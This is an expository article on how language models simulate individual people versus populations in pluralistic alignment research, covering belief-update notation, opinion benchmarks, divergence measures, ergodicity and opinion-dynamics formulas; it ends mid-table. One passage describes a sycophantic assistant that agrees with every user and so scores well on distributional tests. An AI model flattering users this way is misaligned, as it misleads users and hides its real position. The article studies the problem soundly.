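# Intra-agent and inter-agent fidelity in pluralistic alignment: testing whether a model can reproduce one person's reasoning

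## Two ways a simulation of people can be right

A large language model learns from a very large body of text to predict what comes next. Researchers, pollsters and companies now use such models to simulate people. They give the model a survey question, tell it who is supposed to be answering, and take the reply as an estimate of what that person would have said. A simulation can be right about a group, meaning that its replies divide the way a real population's answers do, or right about a particular person. It can easily be right in one way but not the other. A model can even get a perfect score on a test of group accuracy while being wrong about every person in the sample.

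The usual way to make a model answer as a particular person is to describe that person in the prompt, the text the model receives before it replies. *AI Simulations Grounded in Rich Self-Reports Increase Accuracy and Reduce Distortion* (Park, Zou and colleagues, 2024) compared several kinds of description for the same 1,052 American adults. The least detailed was a demographic profile that included age, gender and race. Others used a paragraph that participants had written about themselves, their survey answers, or the transcript of a two-hour spoken interview, which averaged about 6,500 words. Each time, the researchers told the model to imitate the person, then asked it a question whose real answer they had held back. Researchers can also fine-tune a model, which means continuing its training on people's recorded answers.

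A silicon sample is a set of simulated respondents that stands in for a population. *Mind the Gaps* (Dahiya, 2026) traces the term to a paper by Lisa Argyle and colleagues, who checked whether a model recovered the spread of opinion in various subgroups, but not whether it matched the individuals in them. A digital twin is a model given one real person's data and asked to answer as that person would.

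Intra-agent and inter-agent fidelity both matter to pluralistic alignment, which tries to make AI systems represent or serve people with differing values instead of one averaged preference. Sorensen, Moore and colleagues (2024), in *Position: A Roadmap to Pluralistic Alignment*, objected that standard training on human preferences fits a model to the average and so treats disagreement as noise. Most later work is about populations, countries and subgroups. Wu and Bodhwani's (2026) survey, *Pluralistic Alignment in Large Language Models*, treats the modelling of individuals as related to pluralistic alignment but not part of it, because predicting one user accurately is no evidence that a system covers the disagreement in a population, and a system that fits the population well may not suit any given user.

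### Two residents and a street camera

Suppose a city asks two residents, Ruth and Marek, how strongly they support street cameras, and both say 7 out of 10. Ruth wants to feel safe walking home, while Marek hopes cameras will let the city spend less on police. The city then announces that it will keep the footage for years. Ruth starts to wonder who might get hold of a record of her movements. The cameras no longer make her feel safe, so her support drops to 3. Marek stays at 7 because the announcement doesn't affect the police budget.

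Inter-agent fidelity is how well simulated people reproduce the differences and interactions between real people or groups. Intra-agent fidelity is how well a simulation of one real person reproduces that person's views, changes of view and reasons. In both terms, "agent" means the simulated person, not an AI system that carries out tasks.

Before the announcement, a model that answers 7 for both residents is right on every figure a pollster would collect, whatever reasons it would attach to them. Afterwards the real average is 5, and two quite different models can hit it:

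| | Ruth | Marek | Average | Mean error per person |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Real answers | 3 | 7 | 5 | |
| Model A | 7 | 3 | 5 | 4 |
| Model B | 5 | 5 | 5 | 2 |

Model A predicts one 3 and one 7, so it gets both the average and the spread right. Its distributional match, the agreement between the shares of answers it gives and the shares the population gives, is perfect, but it is wrong about each person by four points. Model B also gets the average right, but it predicts the same answer for Ruth and Marek, so it captures none of their disagreement. It still looks better than Model A on mean error.

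In *Item-Mean Surrogates*, Ahn, Mao and Lee (2026) make the general point that shuffling a model's predictions for a question among the participants preserves the average and the spread but destroys the match to each person. Few studies run a check that would detect this. Of the 52 empirical papers they reviewed that apply simulated answers, 35 checked only averages and another 11 also checked the spread. Only six compared predictions with each participant's own answers across several questions.

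The gap also appears in real data. Suchecki and Florès (2026), in *Answering the persona, not the person*, built 14,000 simulated respondents, each from the recorded attributes of one participant in the European Social Survey, and asked them 15 attitude questions. The two models' answers correlated at 0.59 and 0.55 with the typical answer for someone of that profile, where 1 is a perfect match, but at 0.28 and 0.26 with the actual person's answers. The real participants' answers correlated at only 0.44 with the typical answer for their profile, so the simulated people were more typical than the real ones. Both models (Gemini 2.5 Flash and GPT-5-mini) are small and date from 2025, and a stronger one might narrow the gap.

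Simulating individuals accurately guarantees an accurate result for the group only if the simulation is perfect. A model that got every member of a representative sample exactly right would also get the poll right. A good but imperfect model may not. If it placed every resident one point too high, for example, it would rank them all correctly but miss the average by a point. Inter-agent fidelity also includes what happens when Ruth and Marek argue about the cameras, which even accurate separate simulations of them don't establish.

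### Current view, change of view, reasons

Intra-agent fidelity takes in three tasks of rising difficulty. The notation for them comes from Li, Mo and colleagues (2025), in *HugAgent*, a benchmark from the MIT Media Lab that tests whether models can predict how one person reasons. They write a person's belief state as

b = (s, w)

where s is the stance, a score from 1 to 10, and w holds the reason weights, which record how much each of several reasons matters to that stance. Participants supply the weights as ratings from 1 to 5. With safety, police costs and privacy as the reasons, in that order, Ruth might start at (7, [5, 1, 2]) and Marek at (7, [1, 5, 1]). Their stances are identical and their belief states are far apart.

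New evidence e, here the announcement about footage, turns the old belief state into a new one:

b′ = U(b, e)

U stands for whatever process changes the person's first state into the second. Ruth's new state might be (3, [5, 1, 5]), meaning her stance has fallen by four points and privacy now matters a great deal to her. Marek's state is unchanged. Nobody can write U down for a real person, so researchers record b, present e (the intervention), ask again, and treat the second set of answers as b′.

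The first task is to predict a person's current view, b, from other things the person has said. A model can do fairly well at this by guessing the most common answer in the population. If most people in Ruth's town say 7, then 7 is a good guess for Ruth, even if the model has learned nothing from her interview.

In the second task the model has b and e and must predict b′. Stance alone is a poor guide here, because Ruth and Marek had the same stance but ended up with different views. *HugAgent* (Li, Mo and colleagues, 2026), the later version of the benchmark paper, reports that models do worse on this task than on recovering the current view. It was published at the language-processing conference EMNLP.

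The third task is to get the reasons right. A model might correctly predict Ruth's fall to 3 but wrongly attribute it to what years of storage will cost the city. Her stance score wouldn't show the mistake, but a further question could. If the city then finds a free storage provider, the model moves Ruth back up to 7, while the real Ruth stays at 3. When a model has the wrong reasons, its success on a change it has been tested on is no basis for trusting its next prediction.

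Li and colleagues define only two tasks, inferring the belief state and predicting its update, and leave the reasons inside w. There is a case for treating the reasons separately, because a row of weights records little of how someone thinks. A third resident, Ines, starts with exactly the same belief state as Ruth. Ines thinks that old footage will help the police solve old crimes, and when she hears the announcement she goes up to 8. Ruth and Ines have the same b and receive the same e, but they arrive at different b′. If U is a single rule for everybody, and the notation has no separate U for each person, then b must be missing the step from "they keep the footage" to "I am safer" or "I am less safe". A reasoning trace, a record of the steps by which a person or model says it reached a view, can include that step. But it is still only what the person says, and Li and colleagues warn that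 participants may simplify or rationalise when they explain themselves.

Scores on any of these tasks need a ceiling and a floor. The ceiling is often test-retest consistency, which is how closely people repeat their own answers when asked again later. Park and colleagues found 79.5% agreement after two weeks on a standard attitude survey. A natural floor is the population prior, which is what a model would guess about a person from general or demographic knowledge alone.

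### Where the distinction comes from

Li, Wu and colleagues, the group behind HugAgent, had made a rougher version of this distinction earlier in 2025 in *Position: Simulating Society Requires Simulating Thought*. They argued that sounding like a person is poor evidence of reasoning like one. They divided the problem into "diversity", meaning that simulated people should differ as real people do, and "fidelity", meaning that each simulated person should form and revise beliefs coherently and in a way others can trace.

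In October 2025, *HugAgent* recast this in its motivation section as a distinction between inter-agent and intra-agent fidelity. Citing the roadmap by Sorensen and colleagues, it argued that existing pluralistic alignment benchmarks study group dynamics and social influence but "neglect whether models can faithfully reproduce reasoning within a single agent". This criticism is a little too broad, because one kind of benchmark in the roadmap explicitly models individual people's ratings. But a rating only records a person's position at one moment. It does not record what would change that position or why, so the criticism is fair on those points.

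Psychologists had a form of this worry much earlier, about studies that compare people with each other and then draw conclusions about what happens within each person. *Person, Population, Mechanism. Three Main Branches of Psychological Science* describes work by Fisher and colleagues, who used six samples to examine how well group findings apply to individuals. More fearful people were also more avoidant, but within single individuals over time the link varied widely. One subgroup showed no link, and a few people seemed more likely to approach a situation when afraid. A simulation that had learned the group pattern would wrongly predict that those few people are more avoidant when afraid.

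The two vocabularies do not match exactly. Predicting Ruth's current view counts as intra-agent fidelity, but a researcher can score it with one answer from each participant, which a psychologist would still call a comparison between people. The researcher does not need to observe the same person twice until the test is about changes of view.

### What each kind is for

An election forecaster needs inter-agent fidelity but not intra-agent fidelity. *Polling Without People* (Jonaitis, Corcoran and colleagues, 2026) examines whether silicon samples can mimic the respondents in pre-election polls for the 2026 US midterms. The polling company Verasight compared simulated polls with real ones in 14 of that year's Senate races. Its report, *Did Synthetic "Polls" Beat Real Surveys in the 2026 Senate Elections?*, found that simulated polls missed the margin between the two parties by 8.3 points,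 while same-day averages of real polls missed it by 6.4 (both are root-mean-square errors, which count large misses more heavily). Verasight sells surveys of real people, so it has an interest in that result. Error in the margin is still a suitable measure for forecasting, because a forecast doesn't depend on which simulated voter corresponds to which real one.

A delegate has to meet a different standard. In *Language Agents as Digital Representatives in Collective Decision-Making*, Jarrett, Pîslar and colleagues (2025) studied models that stand in for an absent member of a group. They judged a stand-in by whether the group reached results worth as much to its members as when the person took part. This is looser than copying someone word for word, because differences of style that never affect the result do not count. But the stand-in also has to respond to new material. In their case study,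 small groups of people in Britain wrote opinions on a political question, read a draft consensus statement from an AI mediator, and criticised it. To write Ruth's criticism of a draft she has never seen, a model needs some approximation of U as well as a record of b.

Low, Duys and colleagues (2026), in *Habermolt*, put delegates of this kind on a public website, where each one interviews its user and then joins debates while the user is away. Users can correct what a delegate has said for them, but only 8 of the 91 who had submitted an opinion through a delegate hosted by the site had ever revised one. The platform also cannot distinguish a correction made because the delegate misrepresented the user from one made because the user has changed their mind, although the two call for different repairs. In the notation above, a misrepresentation is a wrong b, while a change of mind means that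 b was right until b′ replaced it.

A personal assistant that answers messages or buys things for its owner has the same problem on a smaller scale. For example, a sudden price rise is a piece of evidence e, and the assistant has to do what the owner would want after learning of it.

Simulated deliberation, in which a group of simulated people debate a policy, needs both kinds of fidelity. In their position paper, Li and colleagues imagine a town meeting on flood insurance with simulated rural residents, planners, coastal residents and low-income renters. They all settle on one subsidy plan, talking in general terms about equity and resilience, and nobody mentions the people who might lose their homes. The example is invented, but it is plausible that a simulated renter without a renter's reasons would have no grounds to keep objecting once the others begin to agree.

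## What pluralistic alignment benchmarks test, and what a group match leaves open

Most tests in pluralistic alignment compare a model with a group of people. Their terms come from the 2024 roadmap by Sorensen and colleagues, which describes three ways for a model to be pluralistic and, separately, three types of pluralistic benchmark.

### Three kinds of pluralistic model

An Overton pluralistic model gives all the reasonable answers to a question instead of choosing one. The name comes from the Overton window, the range of policies that the public finds acceptable at a given time. Sorensen and colleagues count an answer as reasonable if the evidence for it is suggestive but inconclusive, or if large parts of the population would agree with it. Asked about street cameras, such a model would present the safety and police-cost arguments for them and the privacy argument against them. Somebody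 still has to decide which answers count as reasonable, and a careless choice can give a fringe view the same standing as a common one.

A steerably pluralistic model can answer from a perspective the user specifies. If the user asks for the view of a privacy campaigner, the reply should follow from what privacy campaigners value. The user can also specify a nationality or an age group, but this risks stereotyping, because people in the same group disagree with each other.

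A distributionally pluralistic model gives each answer as often as some reference population does. If 60% of a city's residents support cameras, 60% of the model's replies should support them. Distributional match measures this property. Such a model also reproduces harmful opinions at whatever rate people hold them, which Sorensen and colleagues list among the limitations of this approach.

One model may not manage all three at once. A reply that lays out every view helps someone decide what they think about cameras, but a pollster can't get a percentage from it.

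### Three kinds of benchmark

Most benchmarks score a model against a single goal. A multi-objective benchmark reports a separate score for each of several goals, such as helpfulness and harmlessness. One model beats another outright only if it does at least as well on every goal and better on at least one.

A trade-off steerable benchmark also tests whether users can shift the balance between goals. The tester steers the model toward several weightings of the goals, scores it under each, and adds up the results. In 2024, Sorensen and colleagues knew of no standard benchmark of this kind for language models.

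A jury-pluralistic benchmark represents particular people. Each juror i has a function jᵢ(x, y), which turns a query x and a response y into a single number, the juror's rating. A welfare function then combines the ratings into one score. Sorensen and colleagues give a family of these functions:

w = (average of jᵢ^(1−α))^(1/(1−α))

When α is 0, this is the ordinary average. As α rises, low ratings count for more, and as α approaches infinity, only the lowest rating matters. (The formula is undefined at α = 1, so the geometric mean replaces it there.) Suppose three jurors rate one response 9, 9 and 3, and all three rate another response 6. The ordinary average favours the first response by 7 to 6. At α = 2, the first response scores 5.4 and the second still scores 6, so the benchmark favours the second response, which no juror rated low.

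The items in the two lists of three don't correspond one to one. For example, the usual test of distributional pluralism compares how often a model gives each answer with how often survey respondents do, so it has a single goal and no jury.

### How a distributional test works

The two best-known question sets date from 2023. Santurkar and colleagues built OpinionQA from Pew Research Center polls of Americans. Durmus and colleagues then built GlobalOpinionQA from international surveys, which lets testers compare a model's answers with those of people in individual countries.

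*Distributional Alignment of LLMs and Its Generalization Properties* (Jo, 2026) quotes one of OpinionQA's 1,506 questions, which asks what priority the US federal government should give to increasing spending on education to improve quality of life for future generations. Rounded to the nearest percent, 54% of respondents chose "a top priority", 34% "an important, but not a top priority", 8% "a lower priority" and 4% "should not be done".

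*Mind the Gap* (2026), which compares language models with public opinion in Asia, calculates the share of human respondents who chose each option as a weighted average. It codes each respondent's chosen option as 1 and the others as 0, then averages across respondents using the survey's demographic weights, which correct for groups that are over- or underrepresented in the sample.

A tester can get the model's shares in three ways. A language model assigns a probability to every possible next token (a word or piece of a word), so the tester can read off the probabilities of "A", "B", "C" and "D" as the first token of the reply. *Demographic Pluralism* (2026), which proposes a method for predicting opinion shares, uses this approach. The tester can also collect many replies and count them, or ask the model to estimate the percentages. Wu and Bodhwani warn that the three methods measure different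 quantities, so scores obtained in different ways are not comparable.

Finally, the tester needs a measure of how far apart the two sets of shares are. Here are the real answers to the education question beside those of two invented models, C and D, with three common measures:

| | Top priority | Important | Lower | Should not be done | Total variation | Jensen–Shannon | Wasserstein |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
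| People | 54% | 34% | 8% | 4% | | | |
| Model C | 74% | 22% | 4% | 0% | 0.20 | 0.046 | 0.32 |
| Model D | 34% | 54% | 8% | 4% | 0.20 | 0.033 | 0.20 |

Total variation is the share of answers that would have to move to make the two rows agree. If P(y) is the share of people who give answer y and Q(y) is the model's share, then

TV = ½ Σ |P(y) − Q(y)|

Model C's gaps are 20, 12, 4 and 4 points. They add up to 40, and half of that is 20 points, or 0.20.

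Jensen–Shannon divergence compares each row with the average of the two, M = ½(P + Q):

JS = ½ KL(P‖M) + ½ KL(Q‖M), where KL(P‖M) = Σ P(y) log(P(y)/M(y))

It is 0 when the rows are identical. With base-2 logarithms, as in the table, it reaches 1 when they have no answer in common.

Wasserstein distance accounts for the order of the answers. Moving someone from "top priority" to "should not be done" covers three steps, so it counts three times as much as moving them to "important".

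Model D gets the most popular answer wrong, yet it ties with Model C on total variation and beats it on the other two measures. Model C gets that answer right but leaves out "should not be done" altogether. Wu and Bodhwani recommend reporting how a model treats rare answers alongside any overall distance, because a small distance can hide an omission like this one.

Even with one measure, the units can cause confusion. Model C's Jensen–Shannon score is 0.046 with base-2 logarithms and 0.032 with natural logarithms. Some papers report the square root, called the Jensen–Shannon distance, which would be 0.21 with base-2 logarithms.

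The choice of measure can also reverse a conclusion. *A Framework for Using and Evaluating LLMs as Surrogate Experts* (2026) describes a comparison of simulated and real answers to a security survey. The models looked close to the people under Jensen–Shannon divergence, but most were far off under chi-square divergence, which heavily penalises errors on rare answers, because they gave too much probability to options that few people had chosen.

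### What the scores have shown

Early results suggested that training a model to be helpful and safe made it a worse match for public opinion. Durmus and colleagues found that models put most of their probability on a few answers where people were more divided. Sorensen and colleagues compared several models before and after such training. The Jensen–Shannon distance from the American public rose from 0.36 to 0.52 for Google's Gemma 7B and from 0.37 to 0.53 for Meta's LLaMA2 13B, but only from 0.40 to 0.42 for GPT-3. The distance between the American and Japanese publics was 0.26, so even before the extra training, all the models were further from Americans than the Japanese were. These are old models, and newer ones may behave differently.

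Part of the mismatch comes from overconfidence. Jo measured an average Wasserstein distance of 0.22 on OpinionQA for a very small model, Llama-3.2 1B. Changing the model's temperature, a setting that flattens or sharpens the probabilities without changing their order, reduced the distance to 0.17. Choosing the best temperature for each question reduced it to 0.11. This last method requires the human answers in advance, so it can't be used for forecasting, but it shows that half of the distance could be removed without changing how the model ranked the answers. Fine-tuning on human answer shares reached 0.13 on questions the model had not seen, without using the human answers to those questions.

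Researchers are still bringing these scores down. The method in *Demographic Pluralism* generates viewpoints for different demographic groups and combines the resulting predictions. Across four models, its Jensen–Shannon divergence on GlobalOpinionQA and a second benchmark, VITAL, was 8.4% to 26.4% lower than that of Modular Pluralism, an earlier method that combines several specialised models. A closer match in the combined shares doesn't establish that the viewpoint generated for, say, retired women resembles what any retired woman thinks.

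*CommunityBench* (Lin and Wei, 2026) covers online communities instead of countries. It contains 12,149 questions from 6,919 Reddit communities. Each question is a post, and the possible answers are comments on it, four on average. The model reads a profile of the community and either picks the comment its members liked best or predicts how their support was divided among the comments. In two other tasks, the model writes a reply in the community's style or identifies which community produced a given pattern of support.

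Nobody surveyed these communities, so Lin and Wei estimated the shares from votes. Reddit's data give only the difference between the votes for and against a comment. A score of 5 could mean 10 for and 5 against, or 100 for and 95 against. Lin and Wei used the post's overall approval rate to infer the votes behind each score, then converted the estimated votes in favour into shares. These only approximate shares of people, since one reader can vote for several comments and another may see only the first.

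They tested 17 models from 2024 and 2025. DeepSeek-V3 was best at picking the favourite comment, with 40% accuracy against roughly 25% for guessing. DeepSeek-R1 was best at predicting the shares, with a Jensen–Shannon divergence of 0.113. However, the comment R1 gave the largest share was the real favourite less than 10% of the time, the worst result of any model. Its ranking of the comments had almost no relation to the real ranking.

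It is odd for a model to do so much worse than guessing, so a technical problem may be partly to blame. Lin and Wei limited replies to 1,024 tokens, which may have cut R1 off before it finished reasoning. The good divergence score is less puzzling, because an even split can also score well. Suppose the real shares on a question are 60%, 20%, 15% and 5%, which is about as divided as the average question in the benchmark. Giving each comment 25% would produce a divergence of 0.117 with base-2 logarithms, and only three of the 17 models scored below 0.12. With natural logarithms, the even split would score 0.081 and beat all 17. One invented question can't represent the whole benchmark, but anyone reporting a divergence should also report what an even split would have scored on the same questions.

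The task of identifying the community has a different weakness. GPT-4o succeeded 84% of the time, but it kept 92% of that accuracy when Lin and Wei removed the vote shares. It must have relied mostly on the topic and wording of the comments rather than on what the community preferred.

### Group dynamics or answer shares

Studying group dynamics or social influence requires people, real or simulated, who respond to each other. Distributional tests don't involve such interaction, which undercuts Li and colleagues' claim that these benchmarks "probe group dynamics and social influence". The respondents to a Pew poll have never met, and the tester puts each question to the model separately. CommunityBench comes a little closer, since Reddit users see each other's comments and votes, but its distribution task uses only the resulting totals. None of the three benchmark classes in the roadmap requires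 interaction either. Benchmarks with interacting agents exist, but they are a separate line of work.

So the claim is wrong about most of these benchmarks, which compare answer shares at a single moment. The other half of the complaint, that they neglect one person's reasoning, is more accurate, even for jury-pluralistic benchmarks, because a juror's rating doesn't record reasons or changes of view. A tester could crudely test for changes of view by adding the announcement about footage to the query and asking Ruth for a second rating, but Sorensen and colleagues don't propose this.

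Distributional tests don't cover reasons either. Wu and Bodhwani point out that a model can match how often people give an answer without recovering why they give it, so a claim that a model's reasons are faithful needs separate evidence.

Vishwarupe, Shadbolt and Jirotka (2026), in *From Sycophantic Consensus to Pluralistic Repair*, object to the same static quality for a different reason. They argue that all three of the roadmap's kinds of pluralism describe a set of responses, whereas a user sees one response at a time, and that response depends on what the user has just said. An assistant that agrees with everybody could do well on a distributional measure, because across all its users it reproduces the spread of opinion they express, yet no user would ever see it disagree. Vishwarupe and colleagues want to test whether a model changes its position for good reasons or because the user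 insisted. They want to test the model's own position, not its predictions about a person, but both kinds of test have to compare what the model says at different moments.

### Whether individuals belong in pluralistic alignment

Wu and Bodhwani's survey gives a count of what researchers in this field have tested. It covers work available up to 14 October 2026. Of the 70 works they collected, 29 stated a pluralistic goal and also named a real group of people as the standard for success. Wu and Bodhwani sorted these papers by goal and by type of group. Some papers belong in more than one cell, so the 29 papers produce 38 entries:

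| | Whole population | Country or region | Subgroup | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Overton | 4 | 0 | 0 | 4 |
| Steerable | 0 | 7 | 9 | 16 |
| Distributional | 3 | 10 | 5 | 18 |

The table has no column for individuals because Wu and Bodhwani excluded them when they defined the columns. A paper that tested only predictions about individual people could not have entered the table, so the missing column is not strong evidence that the field has ignored individuals. The zeros in the Overton row are more informative, because papers on countries and subgroups were eligible for those cells and none qualified.

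Wu and Bodhwani exclude individuals because success with individuals and success with populations don't imply each other. That is correct, but the same is true of populations and subgroups, which they do include. In their example, a population consists of two equal groups, and 80% of the first group and 20% of the second choose option A. A model gets the groups the wrong way round and predicts 20% and 80%. Half of the real population and half of the simulated population choose A, so the total variation distance is 0 overall, but it is 0.6 within each group. Accuracy for a population therefore doesn't imply accuracy for its subgroups, yet both have a column in the table. If the lack of implication is only a reason to report populations and subgroups separately, it should also be only a reason to report individuals separately.

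The formula that Wu and Bodhwani use to combine groups makes individuals look like the end of a scale:

P(y) = Σ w_g P(y | g)

Here w_g is the share of the population in group g, and P(y | g) is the share of that group who give answer y. A tester can shrink the groups until each contains one person, but smaller groups provide less data. With 200 people in a subgroup, the tester can estimate a share and a margin of error. If Ruth answers a question once, the tester can't tell whether her answer reflects a firm view or a passing one.

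Other researchers draw the boundary differently. The roadmap's jury class starts from individual ratings. Lin and Wei treat the individual as one of three levels of alignment, along with the community and a single standard for everyone. They also report that a model simulated individual survey respondents better when trained on community preferences than when given the respondents' demographic details.

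The narrower definition reasonably leaves the case of one customer with a well-fitted assistant to research on personalisation, because pluralism concerns disagreement and that customer isn't disagreeing with anyone. But when a platform sends a delegate to a debate for each of 500 residents, the debate will reflect the residents' real disagreements only to the extent that each delegate represents its resident accurately. Pluralistic alignment for such a system therefore has to include individual accuracy, which the group score can't replace.

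### The same totals from different people

Even two perfect group matches in a row say nothing about who changed their mind. Suppose a city polls the same 100 residents about cameras in spring and again in autumn, and 60 of them are in favour each time. Perhaps nobody has moved. It's also possible that 40 of the supporters turned against cameras while all 40 opponents came round to them:

| | Least switching | Most switching |
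|---|---|---|
| In favour both times | 60 | 20 |
| In favour, then against | 0 | 40 |
| Against, then in favour | 0 | 40 |
| Against both times | 40 | 0 |
| **People who switched** | **0** | **80** |

The number can't go above 80, because an opponent has to replace every supporter the cameras lose, and there are only 40 opponents.

More generally, let p be the share in favour at the first poll, q the share in favour at the second, and a the share in favour both times. Then p − a of the people left and q − a joined, so

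share who switched = p + q − 2a

The polls give p and q but only limit a to a range. It can be no larger than the smaller of p and q, and no smaller than p + q − 1 (or zero, if that is negative). If p and q are both 0.6, a can be anything from 0.2 to 0.6, so the share of switchers can be anything from 0.8 (when a is 0.2) to 0 (when a is 0.6).

Suppose a model gets the shares exactly right in both polls, so its total variation distance is zero each time. If the tester draws each resident's answer independently from those shares at each poll, then on average 36 residents will be in favour both times and 48 will switch. Real people might switch far less often, but both distances would still be zero because they compare only the shares.

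A change in total support is weak evidence of how many people changed sides. If support rises from 50% to 60% after an announcement, anywhere between 10% and 90% of people may have switched. The announcement may have won over 10 people in every 100 and lost none, or won over 50 and lost 40. A city deciding whether to repeat the message would want to know which happened. To find out, it has to link each resident's answers from before and after the announcement instead of keeping only the totals.

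### When a pattern between people holds within a person

Relationships between answers raise the same difficulty. A survey might find that people who are more afraid of crime are more in favour of cameras. But the survey compares different people at one time, so it doesn't show that Ruth's support would go up if she became more afraid.

The pattern across a group can even be the opposite of the pattern within each person. Fisher, Medaglia and Jeronimus (2018), in *Lack of group-to-individual generalizability is a threat to human subjects research*, borrow an example about typing from the psychologist Ellen Hamaker. People who type faster make fewer mistakes, because they tend to be more experienced. Yet any one typist makes more mistakes when typing faster than usual. Every typist in the example reacts to speed in the same way, so differences in skill alone reverse the pattern.

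If a process is ergodic, patterns between people match patterns within a person. The idea comes from thermodynamics, and Peter Molenaar brought it to psychology (Hamaker and Schuurman, 2025, *Ergodicity in psychology*). An ergodic process must be stationary, meaning that its averages, variances and correlations stay the same over time, and homogeneous, meaning that they are the same for every person.

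Both requirements are hard to meet. Learning violates the first, because a student who gets better at mathematics may become less frustrated with it. A test of belief updates effectively violates it too, because it introduces new information to shift people's views. The second requirement fails whenever people differ in their usual level or in how they react. Hamaker and Schuurman give an example based on a 1993 study by Schmitz and Skinner, in which some children put more effort into their schoolwork after feeling in control of it, while others relaxed. Ruth and Ines also differ in how they react, since they started with the same belief state but responded to the announcement in opposite ways.

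Molenaar argued in *A manifesto on psychology as idiographic science* (2004) that these conditions leave the standard statistics of psychology incomplete. ("Idiographic" research studies single individuals.) Hamaker and Schuurman quote him as writing that "what is lacking is the scientific study of the individual." Molenaar and Campbell, in *The new person-specific paradigm in psychology*, add that comparisons between people apply to an individual only in the rare cases where a process meets strict conditions. This mathematical argument covers when a group result applies to an individual, but the size of the error when the conditions fail has to be measured from data.

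Fisher and colleagues analysed six existing datasets from the United States and the Netherlands. In the first, 78 people, 43 of whom had an anxiety or depressive disorder, rated their moods and behaviour in surveys sent four times a day for 30 days. Correlating two of these ratings across one person's surveys shows how they vary together within that person over time, while correlating them across everyone on one occasion shows how they vary together between people. Both analyses use the same participants, so a difference between their results can't come from having studied different people.

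The table gives five of the nine comparisons. The last column is the standard deviation, across people, of the within-person correlations.

| | Average correlation between people | Average correlation within a person | Spread across persons |
|---|---|---|---|
| Depressed mood and loss of pleasure | 0.75 | 0.47 | 0.23 |
| Depressed mood and worry | 0.71 | 0.40 | 0.22 |
| Fear and avoidance | 0.46 | 0.23 | 0.23 |
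| Positive and negative mood, depression trial | −0.26 | −0.33 | 0.28 |
| Positive and negative mood (low-arousal), Dutch diary study | −0.66 | −0.46 | 0.21 |

By the researchers' count, the averages agreed in four of the nine comparisons. But an average that agrees can still be a poor guide to one person, because the correlations vary so much from person to person. For fear and avoidance, the spread is as large as the average, which is why some people showed no link at all. Chance explains little of this variation, since with about 130 surveys per person it would produce a spread of roughly 0.08, and the spread was still 0.21 after the researchers removed the carry-over from one survey to the next.

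Fisher and colleagues also report that ratings varied between 3.8 and 13.2 times as much within individuals as within groups, but this is much weaker evidence than their correlations. Their figure for groups is the variation in an average over dozens of people, and averages vary less than single ratings. An average of 78 independent ratings would vary about nine times less than a single rating. The ratios in the sample of that size were between 7 and 10, close to what averaging alone would produce.

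None of the six datasets includes opinions about policy, which probably change more slowly than moods do. A tester therefore can't use these figures to estimate how often a survey pattern would be misleading about Ruth's support for the cameras. To learn how fear affects her support, the tester would have to measure both in Ruth more than once.

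## Testing how opinions move in groups

A few recent studies measure the same people before and after they hear from others, then check whether simulated people move in the same way. Their procedure has five steps:

1. Record each person's opinion, along with demographic or other details.
2. Let the person read other people's arguments, see their ratings or talk to them, and keep a record of what the person saw.
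3. Ask for the person's opinion again.
4. Set up a simulated person for each real one, and take it through the same stages.
5. Compare the movement.

Researchers can compare whole groups, for example by checking whether simulated groups come as close to agreement as real ones. They can also compare each simulated person with the real person it represents. Only the second comparison is relevant to intra-agent fidelity.

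### Two formulas for social influence

Researchers simulated opinion change with formulas long before language models existed, and two of these formulas are still the usual yardsticks. In the DeGroot model, which takes its name from the statistician Morris DeGroot, each person's new opinion is a weighted average of everyone's current opinions:

xᵢ(k+1) = Σ wᵢⱼ xⱼ(k)

Here xⱼ(k) is person j's opinion after k rounds of discussion, and wᵢⱼ is the weight person i puts on it. Each person's weights, including the weight on their own opinion, add up to 1.

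After the announcement about footage, Ruth's support for cameras was 3, Marek's was 7 and Ines's was 8. Suppose they meet, and each puts a weight of ½ on their own opinion and ¼ on each of the others'. After one round, Ruth's support is ½ × 3 + ¼ × 7 + ¼ × 8 = 5.25. Further rounds bring all three to 6. Whenever everybody puts some weight on everybody else's opinion, the DeGroot model ends in complete agreement.

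The Friedkin-Johnsen model allows for resistance by tying people to their starting opinions. *Learning hidden influences in large-scale dynamical social networks* (2020) gives the rule for one person as

xᵢ(k+1) = λᵢ Σ wᵢⱼ xⱼ(k) + (1 − λᵢ) xᵢ(0)

where λᵢ is the person's susceptibility. Someone with a susceptibility of 0 never moves, and someone with a susceptibility of 1 follows the DeGroot rule. Suppose Ruth and Ines have a susceptibility of 0.5 and Marek has a susceptibility of 1. Ruth's first step now takes her to ½ × 5.25 + ½ × 3, or about 4.13.

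| | Start | DeGroot, one round | DeGroot, end | Friedkin-Johnsen, one round | Friedkin-Johnsen, end |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ruth | 3 | 5.25 | 6 | 4.13 | 4.07 |
| Marek | 7 | 6.25 | 6 | 6.25 | 5.50 |
| Ines | 8 | 6.50 | 6 | 7.25 | 6.93 |
| Standard deviation | 2.16 | 0.54 | 0 | 1.30 | 1.17 |

Marek has no tie to his starting opinion, so he ends up halfway between the other two. Ruth and Ines stay almost three points apart however long they talk.

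The Friedkin-Johnsen model has better evidence. According to *A Tutorial on Modeling and Analysis of Dynamic Social Networks. Part I* (2017), experiments have validated it for small and medium-sized groups. *Countering Election Sway* (2025) cites Friedkin and Bullo's view that no other model of this kind has been tested in a consistent series of experiments on people. But both formulas treat an opinion as a single number, so they can describe how far Ruth's opinion moves but not what caused the change.

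*Simulating Online Social Media Conversations on Controversial Topics Using AI Agents* (Composta, Fontana and colleagues, 2026) used language models to simulate a social network of 100 users for 21 virtual days, with political leanings drawn from Twitter data on the 2022 Italian election. It compared the results with the Friedkin-Johnsen model's predictions for the same network. Party averages followed broadly similar paths under both methods and often drifted towards neutral, though the language models' opinions tended to jump where the formula's moved gradually. Because this is a group-level comparison between two simulations, it doesn't establish that Italian voters' opinions moved like those in either one.

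### Supplied and generated starting views

A tester can either tell the model a person's initial opinion or have the model infer it. *LLMs struggle to simulate human belief updates in controlled environments* (Pohl, Mehta and colleagues, 2026) tests both approaches. In the study, 391 people in Britain used a five-point scale to rate their agreement with statements about universal basic income, penalty shootouts in football and weight-loss drugs. On each topic, they then read three comments from a Reddit debating forum, rated their agreement again, and ranked the comments by how convincing they were.

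Six models then simulated each participant. In the main test, the prompt included the participant's starting stance, familiarity with the topic, demographics and personality scores. The table shows how far the simulated final stances were from the real ones. The bias is the average of the real stance minus the simulated one, so errors in opposite directions cancel out. The error per person avoids this by ignoring direction.

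| | Average bias | Average error per person |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5-Mini | 0.01 | 0.82 |
| Gemini-3-Flash-Preview | −0.02 | 0.64 |
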